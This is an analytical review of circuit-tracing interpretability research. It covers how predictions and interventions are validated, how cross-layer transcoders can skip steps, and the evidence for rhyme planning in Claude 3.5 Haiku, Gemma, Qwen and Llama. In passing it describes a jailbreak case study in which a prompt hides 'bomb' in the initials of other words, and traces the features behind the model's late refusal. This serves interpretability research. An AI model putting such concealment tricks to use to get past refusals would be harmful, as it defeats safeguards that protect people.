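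Lindsey and colleagues use these surprises to defend their microscope approach, which they call bottom-up, arguing that training may produce mechanisms nobody anticipates. Once researchers have a hypothesis, they can often test it with simpler tools, such as a linear probe, a small classifier trained to read one property off a model's activations. Thinking of the hypothesis is usually harder, and Lindsey and colleagues expect it to get harder still as models become more capable.

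They also argue that a researcher who works by guessing must test every guess, so the difficulty of guessing correctly multiplies the effort of testing. To probe for planned rhymes, for example, a researcher might have to collect many poems written by the model and train classifiers to predict the last word of each line before the model writes it. Few people would do that on a hunch. With a trained transcoder and a good interface, an experienced reader can sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it takes longer.

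This is a good case for exploration. Anthropic also concedes in its summary that other methods can analyse the same problems and often have, so the claim is about the speed and breadth of discovery. But the argument does not establish that the findings were predictions.

Researchers who expected improvisation had no motive to interpret their features as planning, so their surprise is some protection against wishful labelling. But the surprise shows only that they had not assumed the result. It does not show that their research programme implied planning, and the programme's hard core is equally compatible with improvisation.

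There is a second problem. A surprising hypothesis is one that people thought unlikely, and an unlikely hypothesis needs more evidence, not less. Suppose that before the graph was drawn a researcher gave planning a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that planned-word features would show up in the graph with probability 0.9 if the model plans and 0.3 if it doesn't, because the transcoder sometimes produces misleading features. After seeing the graph, the researcher should believe in planning with probability

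$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.43.$$

Someone who started with a probability of 0.5 would end at 0.75 on the same evidence. These numbers are only illustrations. The researcher's surprise reflects the low starting probability of 0.2. It doesn't strengthen the evidence, so interventions and tests on other models have to make the finding convincing.

Exploration and preregistration are compatible. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) addresses the worry that registering hypotheses would prevent chance discoveries. It allows researchers to explore as much as they like, provided they label the work as exploratory. Anthropic's team could have drawn the rabbit graph without a hypothesis, then posted their predictions for each intervention before running any of them.

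### What a dated record would need

A useful record of a prediction has a date that other people can check. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of communicating language models, saved each registered prediction to a file before the data were collected and recorded the file's timestamp and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper notes that these are local records, not entries in a third-party registry. Readers still have to trust whoever keeps the repository, but less than they would have to trust someone's memory.

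The record also has to include failed attempts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* proposes that researchers disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Similar disclosure is needed for the automated system described in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). In that system, a language model proposes what a component does and must write down the expected result before it runs a causal experiment. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, the system proposes another. Each prediction comes before its test, but passing on the tenth try is weaker evidence for a hypothesis than passing on the first, so readers need to know the number of tries.

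If a prediction is that a finding will hold in other models, its record must also specify which models count. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to a test before the model they will run it on exists, with a rule precise enough for others to decide whether a new release qualifies. The proposal concerns experiments on models' outputs, but it would suit circuit tracing well. A record for the rhyme finding might specify a fixed list of fifty couplets and the next open-weight model from a named company, since nobody could have tuned the claim to a model that didn't exist yet. The prediction might be that suppressing the planned-word features before the second line changes the final word in at least 30 couplets, while suppressing an equal number of randomly chosen features changes it in no more than 5.

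Several interpretability researchers have begun to record their predictions before they see the results. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of why language models write wrong signs in determinants and integrals, committed six predictions per model to version control, each with a numerical pass mark, before computing anything on the held-out data. It explains that anyone who measures enough things will find something that looks like control over the model. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) registered a prediction about the geometry of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma, Google's family of open models, and found the reverse. The researchers had fixed the analysis beforehand, so they could not rework it to make the prediction succeed.

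*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model keeps as training continues, contains a ledger of registered predictions, some about mechanisms. The researchers had listed in advance the results that would count as refutations. Seven of these applied, and two occurred. The ledger also has a category for predictions that nobody could score because an instrument or intervention failed a validity check. Circuit tracing would benefit from such a category. If researchers said in advance how large the error nodes may be before a graph is unusable, they could not blame the transcoder only when a result disappointed them.

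Setting a pass mark in advance does not make a result informative if the test cannot fail. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) describes an example. McCann trained a tiny transformer to process sequences of brackets and set four numerical standards for having explained it. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of replacing a component's activity with its average. The method originally planned for making these predictions gave a negative correlation on three of five training runs. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions must mathematically equal the measured effects, and the correlation rose above 0.9995. McCann calls this a tautological pass and tells readers not to take it as evidence about the mechanism. When McCann used one training run to predict effects in another, a test that could fail, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

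None of these four studies concerns rhymes, state capitals, shared languages or addition. For those findings, the best dated record is the pair of papers from March 2025, which anyone can now use to make predictions about models that nobody had yet examined. Hanna and Ameisen later did something close to this for rhyme planning. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), they required that a representation predict the rhyme word before the model produces it and that it causally affect that word. Either condition could fail. Ameisen worked on both March 2025 papers, so their study is not a fully independent test of the claim.

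## Checking whether an intervention was a real test

Anthropic's researchers used the same transcoder to supply the features in the attribution graph and to determine what suppressing those features meant inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed a group of features and saw the effects they expected, some of those effects would have appeared even if the graph described the model incorrectly. Only effects that could have failed to appear can confirm a prediction.

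### What constrained patching guarantees

Ameisen and colleagues call their intervention method constrained patching. Suppose that in the graph for "The beekeeper opened the", a "beekeeping" feature in layer 2 excites a "homes for animals" feature in layer 4, which excites a "say hive" feature in layer 8, which raises the score of "hive". A researcher would test this chain by suppressing "beekeeping" in five steps.

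1. She runs the original model on the prompt and records its attention patterns and the output of every MLP layer.
2. She picks an intervention layer, say layer 5. For each layer from 2 to 5, she uses the transcoder to work out what "beekeeping" contributes to the MLP output, and changes that contribution, for instance by reversing its sign.
3. She clamps the MLP outputs of layers 2 to 5 at the altered values, so the model has to use them whatever its own MLP layers would have computed.
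4. She lets the later layers run normally, except that the attention patterns stay as she recorded them.
5. She passes the model's internal state through the transcoder to see how active the other features are now, and notes which word the model produces.

The clamping prevents double counting. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, and in the original model the output of layer 3 may already depend on the output of layer 2. If the researcher added her change at each layer as the model ran, layer 3 would receive it twice, once directly and once through layer 2. However, clamping also prevents the model from reacting to the change until after layer 5.

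"Homes for animals" lies inside the clamped range. Its input falls by the amount on the graph's edge because the researcher calculated that edge from the same transcoder weights and attention patterns she then used to make the change. Ameisen and colleagues concede in an appendix that direct effects like this are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The result is almost certain whether the hypothesis is true or false, so a reader who gave the hypothesis a 50% chance beforehand should still give it 50%.

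"Say hive" lies beyond the range, where the original model's own layers can affect the result. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways the experiment can contradict the graph there. Mechanisms missing from the graph may outweigh a direct effect, or an indirect effect may not exist in the original model because the stand-in connects "beekeeping" to "say hive" through steps that don't occur in the original. Checking whether "say hive" drops is therefore a real test, though the researcher still needs the transcoder to measure it.

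Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, which are simple to interpret and free of these complications. For example, a reader can see without a transcoder that the model has written "door" instead of "hive".

Some changes in output are easy to get. A feature like "say hive" pushes the model directly towards the word "hive", so removing the feature's contribution will usually make that word less likely. A harder test is whether the model switches to a particular new answer that the graph gives reason to expect. In one case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested what to ask a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. The graph showed features for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, and weaker ones for disease of the bile ducts and gallbladder. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion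 became decreased appetite, a common symptom of bile duct and gallbladder disease. General damage to the model would probably not have produced that answer.

### Choices that make success easier

Constrained patching leaves the researcher several choices that affect how impressive a success is, including the intervention layer. A short clamped range misses part of what a feature writes, while a long one also clamps the layers that were supposed to respond. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried a series of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The effect size they report is therefore usually the largest of several, though this doesn't make the direction of the effect suspect.

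Holding attention patterns fixed during an intervention can lead to the wrong conclusion about what features do. In the jailbreak case study, Lindsey and colleagues set the sentence-boundary features behind the model's late refusal to zero. The model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly instead when attention was frozen, but it kept complying with the request when attention was free to change. They concluded that the key mechanism runs through attention and does not appear in their graphs.

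Researchers also choose how strong an intervention is. Setting a feature to zero often has little effect on the output, so Ameisen and colleagues commonly set features to negative multiples of their original values. For the acronym prompt, reversing the sign of a feature that promotes A as the second letter made only a minor difference, and they had to set it to negative five times its original value to see an effect. When they add a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often make it much more active than it normally gets. They call these choices "somewhat ad-hoc". In the experiments that turned antonyms into synonyms, Lindsey and colleagues applied six times the normal activation, which they describe as unnatural, although the answer switched at about four times in all three languages.

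Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they have to overcompensate because each experiment captures only part of a mechanism. If a model represents "beekeeping" with ten features and the transcoder has captured only three, a researcher has to push those three much harder to cancel the other seven. This is plausible, but researchers would also have to push hard if the features were minor contributors that matter only when amplified. A published curve of effect against strength would help readers tell the two explanations apart. An effect that appears at ordinary strengths and grows steadily is better evidence than one that appears only at an extreme setting.

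When an intervention is strong, almost any disturbance of the same size might have changed the answer. Researchers can check this by disturbing something else by the same amount. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a matched-random control, which is a random set of features with the same number in each layer as the labelled set. The researchers draw it from outside every labelled group, so the two sets should differ only in whether they match the concept. If suppressing the random features removes "hive" about as often as suppressing the "beekeeping" features does, the experiment gives no evidence that the "beekeeping" features have a specific role in producing "hive".

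But a comparison with random features can't establish that the label is right. Researchers pick features for a graph because they influence the output, and most random features hardly influence it. The chosen features would therefore tend to have a larger effect even if their label were wrong. To test the label, researchers need to compare the chosen features with others that have a similar but distinct meaning.

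Lindsey and colleagues made such a comparison in the jailbreak study, where the prompt hides the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. They suspected that the model had spelled out the word without recognising a request to *make* a bomb. Activating a "make a bomb" feature at ten times the level it reached later in the response could cause an immediate refusal. Activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most, at any strength they tried. This difference supports the specific label "make a bomb" much better than suppressing a feature and watching the answer change.

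### How closely the stand-in follows the model

Mechanistic faithfulness is about the steps a model takes, but most of the published scores measure only results. Nearly all of the scores come from the 18-layer research model. They don't carry over directly to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the four findings, because its normalised reconstruction error was about twice the 11.5% for the research model's largest transcoder.

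In the hardest of these tests, the uncorrected replacement model matched the original only half the time. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text.

Two other scores measure how much of a graph consists of error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to capture. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt. It was 0.61 for a sentence that the model completed with "telephone", so error nodes supplied the other 39%. Completeness is more lenient because it doesn't require an unbroken path back to the prompt. It is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or words of the prompt, and it was 0.80 for the same graph. When researchers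 prune a graph, they count the removed nodes as errors too, and the 55-node acronym graph scored 0.70.

An average can hide a complete failure in the part of a prompt that matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal began. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the simplified sketches that accompany their case studies, because the sketches leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that mark a prompt as arithmetic. Readers therefore have no figure for how much of the model's behaviour each sketch explains.

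Researchers outside Anthropic can now reach scores comparable to Anthropic's. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, two small models with public weights. These scores suggest that the method works outside Anthropic, but they do not prove that the newer transcoders are better, because the models differ. A transcoder with a high score may still not take the same steps as the original model.

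To test how well graphs predict the effects of interventions, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on downstream features. They ranked pairs of features by influence in the graph and by the size of the measured effect. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This is respectable, but the comparison ignored whether one feature excited or inhibited the other. It also used constrained patching over a range that extended two layers past the removed feature, so some of the agreement was probably nearly forced.

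In a broader test with less reassuring results, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared how their internal states shifted. One layer later, the shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Over further layers, the directions gradually diverged, and the size of the shifts could become badly wrong, more so with larger transcoders.

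Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems at odds with the success of their case studies, and suspect that several factors explain it. One is that the case-study tests are very coarse. The researchers usually alter a whole group of features, check whether others go up or down, and use the layer that works best. In principle, a graph can be used to predict how strongly any feature will affect any other, and they found that these predictions were reasonably good a few layers downstream but much worse many layers downstream. A short chain between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long one, unless the researchers have tested the long chain's links separately.

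### A transcoder that skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed at the 2026 ICML conference, describes a transcoder that reproduces a model's results perfectly but gets the steps wrong. The researchers knew the steps were wrong because they had built the model by hand. The model takes four inputs, each either 1 (true) or −1 (false), and decides whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true.

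The model does this in two layers. The four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs in pairs:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A single neuron in the second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, then $e$ and $g$ are both 1, and $i = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, which means yes. If $c$ and $d$ are equal, $g$ and $h$ are both 0, and $i$ can't exceed 0. The second layer therefore depends on the first layer's results.

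The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. When they put enough pressure on it to use few features, it reproduced both layers without error using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of these detected the four combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. In effect, the transcoder had learned a table of answers. A graph made from it would show arrows from the inputs directly to the answer, although the real model needs an intermediate step.

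The training penalty rewards this. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each feature according to its activity multiplied by the length of all its output weights, joined into one long vector. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $n$ layers. By Pythagoras's theorem, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{n}.$$

If $n$ separate features each wrote to one layer, their lengths would add up to $n$. With four layers, the penalty is 2 for a single feature that writes to all of them and 4 for four separate features, as long as activity is low enough for the penalty to grow in proportion to length. A transcoder can therefore reduce its penalty by detecting something early and writing its later consequences directly, even if the original model computes them one after another.

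The evidence from real models is preliminary. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Single-layer transcoders trained with a joint objective showed no such imbalance. In Gemma 2, the cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model recalls a passage from a software licence purely by memorisation, while the single-layer transcoders showed general grammatical features contributing as well. Nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the cross-layer account could be correct.

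Ameisen and colleagues had already pointed out this risk in March 2025. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction. They wrote that if the original model also works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful. They accepted the risk because cross-layer graphs are shorter and a single missing feature is less likely to break a chain in them. They relied on interventions to check faithfulness afterwards.

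Verification of that kind may not catch a skipped step. In the hand-built model, suppose someone suppresses a first-layer feature that recognises a yes combination. The answer changes, as the one-step graph implies, but a correct two-step graph would imply the same change, because the second layer depends on the first. The result confirms that the feature matters, but not how many steps follow it. Finding that out requires interfering with the step itself. Removing the second-layer neuron destroys the model's answer, even though the transcoder shows nothing happening in that layer.

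For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this problem gives more reason to doubt shortcuts than intermediate steps. The penalty tends to make a transcoder leave steps out, so it probably doesn't explain a Texas feature between Dallas and Austin. But it could explain some of the direct link from Dallas to Austin. Outsiders can't measure how much without the model's weights.

### A mechanism that was already known

Another way to test the method is to apply it to a computation that people have already worked out by other means. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. When GPT-2 Small reads "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it has to continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons that jointly suppress years before the starting year and promote years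 after it.

Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 Small. The resulting replacement model reached 59% token accuracy, similar to Anthropic's results. The researchers made a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the most influence on the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year across about a hundred prompts and calculated which answers each feature promoted and which it suppressed.

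Goodfire found features that become active before large numbers, as the known mechanism would suggest. But the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the war had begun in '90. Other features depended too narrowly on the starting year, and one contributed only when it was 11. An influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire also found a feature with no clear counterpart in the earlier work. It promotes even numbers after odd ones and is active in phrases like "pros and cons".

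Goodfire regards this as a successful replication, since the method found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study. That seems fair if the aim is to find leads, but the evidence that the method recovers a mechanism is mixed. The task is to compare the answer with the starting year, and some of the most influential features barely depended on the starting year, though many narrow features could still add up to the right comparison. Goodfire also notes that it chose its features from a single prompt and that its calculation treats each feature in isolation. The write-up reports no interventions, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-2 uses these features in the way their labels suggest.

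The replication also shows how much the researchers' prior knowledge can help. They knew what a correct account should look like and hand-picked features with clear interpretations. Someone who didn't know about the 2023 circuit might have given the even-number feature a much bigger role. A stronger test would be to give the graph to people who don't know the answer and score the mechanism they propose.

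### How much weight each check deserves

When researchers use the same transcoder to form a hypothesis and to test it, a successful result is weaker evidence the more easily it could have occurred if the proposed mechanism were wrong.

| Successful check | Could it easily occur if the mechanism were wrong? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A directly linked feature inside the clamped range changes | Yes, the method nearly guarantees it | None |
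| The original answer becomes less likely | Yes, because researchers chose the features for their influence on it | Little |
| The answer changes, but not when researchers disturb matched random features | Less easily, though the label could still be wrong | Moderate |
| A feature several steps beyond the clamped range changes as expected | Less easily, though the transcoder also does the measuring | Moderate |
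| The model switches to a specific new answer that the graph implied | Not easily, especially if features with similar meanings fail to cause the switch | Strong evidence of what the features do |
| A method without a transcoder finds the same intermediate step, and blocking that step changes the answer | Hardly at all | Strongest, and the best evidence about the order of steps |

These weights assume ordinary settings. A check deserves less weight if it worked only at several times the normal activation or if the researchers tried many layers and reported the best, and more if they fixed the strength and layer in advance. A failure in the first row points to a fault in the experiment, since the method nearly guarantees the predicted result. A failure in a lower row normally counts against the proposed mechanism.

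## Worked example: planning in rhyming poetry

Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes, although they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead", according to Anthropic's summary for general readers. They had guessed that the model wrote each line word by word and chose a rhyme only at the end, which they called improvisation. In that case, the attribution graph for the last word should have shown two parallel paths meeting at that word, one favouring words that made sense and the other favouring words that rhymed. Instead, the graph showed that features for possible rhyme words were active before the line began.

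The main finding is that the model plans both forward and backward. In forward planning, a model forms an early representation of a later word or rhyme, and that representation causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the model also uses the representation to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme. A model that only planned forward might choose "night" in advance, write most of the line without regard to it, and end with "night" whether or not it fits. Most of the later disagreement is about backward planning and where in the text the early representation has to be.

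### What people expected before 2025

Improvisation was a reasonable guess, because a model can rhyme without planning. Suppose a line ends in "true". In the poems a model learned from, the next line often ends in "you", so it also tends to contain words that come before "you", such as "with". A model that has picked up this pattern may write "he'll be friends with" and then produce "you" because it fits, without having represented "you" any earlier. A 2023 forum post on whether language models anticipate their own words explained a poem by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, this way. Its author thought rhyme was one of the likelier places to find anticipation, since rhyming rules out most words, but found no clear example.

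Other researchers had already found information about later words inside language models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that Pal and colleagues decoded future tokens from a model's activations in 2023, though Pal and colleagues did not call this planning. Hanna and Ameisen also mention 2024 work by Wu and colleagues on representations that do not help predict the next token. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence of planning too, some of it from game-playing models.

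Decoding a later word from a model's early representation does not by itself show planning. Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict several of its future tokens, but counting in twos takes no planning. To show planning, researchers have to change the early representation and see whether the later word changes too.

So in early 2025, a well-informed person might have expected a model to carry some information about its upcoming rhyme. They would have been more surprised that the model had picked particular words and was writing towards them.

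### The rabbit experiments

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced "rabbit" back through the attribution graph to the newline token between the two lines. At that token, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted the output "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

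When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model ended the line with "habit". They had reason to expect this, because "habit" was the other candidate in the graph. They also added a "green" feature from a different poem, and the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which does not rhyme with "grab it". A model that searched for a rhyme only at the last word would probably not have ended the line with "green".

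They then tried the same change at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". It had an effect only at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were not active on any other token, so suppressing them elsewhere could hardly have worked. But if the "green" feature simply pushed the model towards that word, adding it late in the line should have been at least as effective as adding it at the newline. The result suggests that the model retrieves the planned word from the newline when it processes later tokens.

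The evidence for backward planning comes from the words in the middle of the line. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used a different transition that suited "habit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, quote the resulting line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is the most informative experiment in the case study because "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so a learned association between a rhyme sound and the words that usually precede it cannot explain why the wording changed. The model must have been using information about the particular word.

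For a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues tried adding the "rabbit" and "green" features on a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the matching word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the "green" feature led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They also present "Soft and slow like a timid hare" as a success for "rabbit", though it ends in "hare" instead. The line still leads up to a small animal, so the feature probably represents the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

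Another possibility is that the added feature sets a topic and the model then writes about rabbits. But a word related to the topic could appear anywhere in a line, and in most cases the added word came exactly where the rhyme belonged. It would help to know how often the word also appeared earlier in the line.

The 70% figure measures how often Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a plan that someone has inserted, not how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found the model's own planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or that the model does not always plan, so the rate of planning remains unknown.

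### Where other models keep the rhyme

If planning at the newline is a common mechanism, interfering with the newline should change the rhyme in other models too. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this in 14 models with public weights from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3 families. They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", then copied the state at a single position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. If the second line now rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear", that position carried information about the rhyme.

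Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. In Gemma-3-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights), copying the newline changed the rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Copying the last word of the first line worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30, just as copying the newline began to work, a shift Ma and Rui call a handoff.

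The other 13 models showed no such handoff. When Ma and Rui copied the newline at all layers, the rhyme changed in 67% of samples in Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7% in any other model. In the larger models, copying the last word of the first line changed the rhyme most of the time. Even Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, kept relying on the word it had to rhyme with.

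More models had information about the rhyme at the newline than used it. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the coming rhyme word from the model's state at a given position. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. The rhyme words that the probes could predict came about eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess from word frequencies, so the models did not have a general ability to predict later tokens.

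Ma and Rui suggest one reason why a newline might encode a rhyme that the model doesn't use. The newline comes right after the word to be rhymed and may attend to it strongly, so it would pick up information about the rhyme whether or not later steps use it. Without the patching experiment, the probes would have made planning look much more common than it was.

Maar and colleagues reached a similar result about position with a different technique. They worked with ten rhyme families, each a set of words that rhyme with one another. To steer a model from rhymes for "sick" to rhymes for "pain", they averaged its internal state over 85 first lines of each kind and took the difference:

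$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}}\right)$$

They added this vector at one token of a new first line and counted how often the second line rhymed with "pain". Steering the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models they tried, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, though it worked less well in two that rhymed poorly without steering. Steering the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

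The two studies therefore agree about Gemma-3-27B, even though they used different first lines and changed the model in different ways. Ma and Rui cross-checked with steering and also found the handoff in Gemma-3-27B and no newline effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. So some form of planning at the newline exists outside Claude, but few of the models tested rely on it.

### The rabbit prompt in a small model

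In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that pointed towards a word the model would write later. Suppressing such a feature also had to change the next word and at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the text.

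They checked every prediction leading up to the rhyme and found no features that met both conditions. In the computation behind "habit", one group of features responded to sounds such as "et", and another responded to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step. This is close to the circuit Anthropic's researchers had expected to find in Claude, in which sound and meaning combine at the end of the line.

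By the same criteria, Gemma-2-2B does plan in some other tasks. When it wrote code to sort a list by the second item of each entry, it produced a comma partly because of a feature for the "1" that it would need later. When the researchers suppressed that feature, it closed the bracket instead. So the method can detect planning in this model, even though it found none in the poem. But the detailed poetry result concerns only one couplet, and a feature for a rhyme sound might fail the first condition because it points to no particular word.

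Another study of the same model at first appeared to contradict this result. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, used cross-layer transcoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and reported that Anthropic's planning site replicated in both. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's name for an early decision that later layers do not correct. He gave each model a poem that lacked only its final word, suppressed features for the natural rhyme and added a feature for another word at each token in turn.

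In his main example, adding a feature for "around" at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of that word to 46%. Adding it at most other tokens left the probability at about one in 20 million. He tried 136 pairings of prompt and alternative rhyme on Gemma with the smaller of its two transcoders. The effect peaked at the last token in 95 of them, but in 98 of the 136, the probability of the added word was below one in a million even at its peak.

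The last token of that prompt comes immediately before the missing rhyme word. One would also expect an effect there if the model were improvising, since an improvising model chooses the word at that point. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the effective position was the newline, several words earlier. In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin writes that later experiments showed the newline had no causal effect in either model. He now claims to have replicated only the finding that the effect depends on a single position. His corrected result fits what Nainani and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B.

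### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

Steering the end of the first line can change the final rhyme, but this doesn't show that the earlier words in the second line prepare for that rhyme. To test for this preparation, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second. A second line that ended in "trick", for example, might become "And stood for years, enduring every". They then asked the model to supply the last word again and counted how often the new word belonged to the original rhyme family. With the first line gone, there is nothing to rhyme with, so only the wording of the second line can favour a word from that family.

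In all the models Maar and colleagues tested, the original rhyme family came back more often than chance. Lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to their own. For example, without steering, Gemma2 9B followed "a bird's wing" with a line ending in "where true joy will sing". Steered towards rhymes for "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so steering also changed several words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan, if only weakly.

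Learned associations could account for some of this. If lines that follow "wing" tend to contain words suited to "sing", a model steered to treat the first line as ending in the sound of "light" may start using words suited to that sound. It could do this without having chosen "light" or any other particular word. The rabbit experiment is better evidence that the model chooses a particular word, because the rhyme sound stayed the same while the planned word changed.

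Hanna and Ameisen used a different test on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found little backward planning. They had a larger Qwen-3 model write couplets on 43 topics and kept 985 first lines for smaller models to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. They then looked for features that represent rhyme sounds at the end of the first line, strongly suppressed those for the original rhyme, and amplified those for a new one. This changed the ending in the larger models, and about 40% of the lines rhymed with the new sound, which is evidence of forward planning.

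They next took the second line the model wrote under steering and the one it wrote originally, and removed the last word of each. With the steering still on, they had the model complete both. If the model had built the steered line around the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing that line. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line.

Their attribution graphs suggest that this is because Qwen-3 14B can look up the rhyme sound when it needs it, so it doesn't have to choose a word earlier. The model starts the second line with little regard to how the line will end. Near the end, features that detect this position cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and pick up the rhyme sound.

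In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen did find active features for a particular coming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". When they activated features of this type in short children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote whole phrases that led to the word. Hanna and Ameisen describe this as local planning, over a short phrase rather than a line.

The evidence for backward planning is much stronger over a distance of one word. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. All five models usually got "a" right. Only the 14-billion-parameter model also got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always chose "a".

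The graphs contained features for "accountant" at the word "is". Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying the features by five made the models much better at it in cases they had got wrong, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is the more common article and the models choose it by default.

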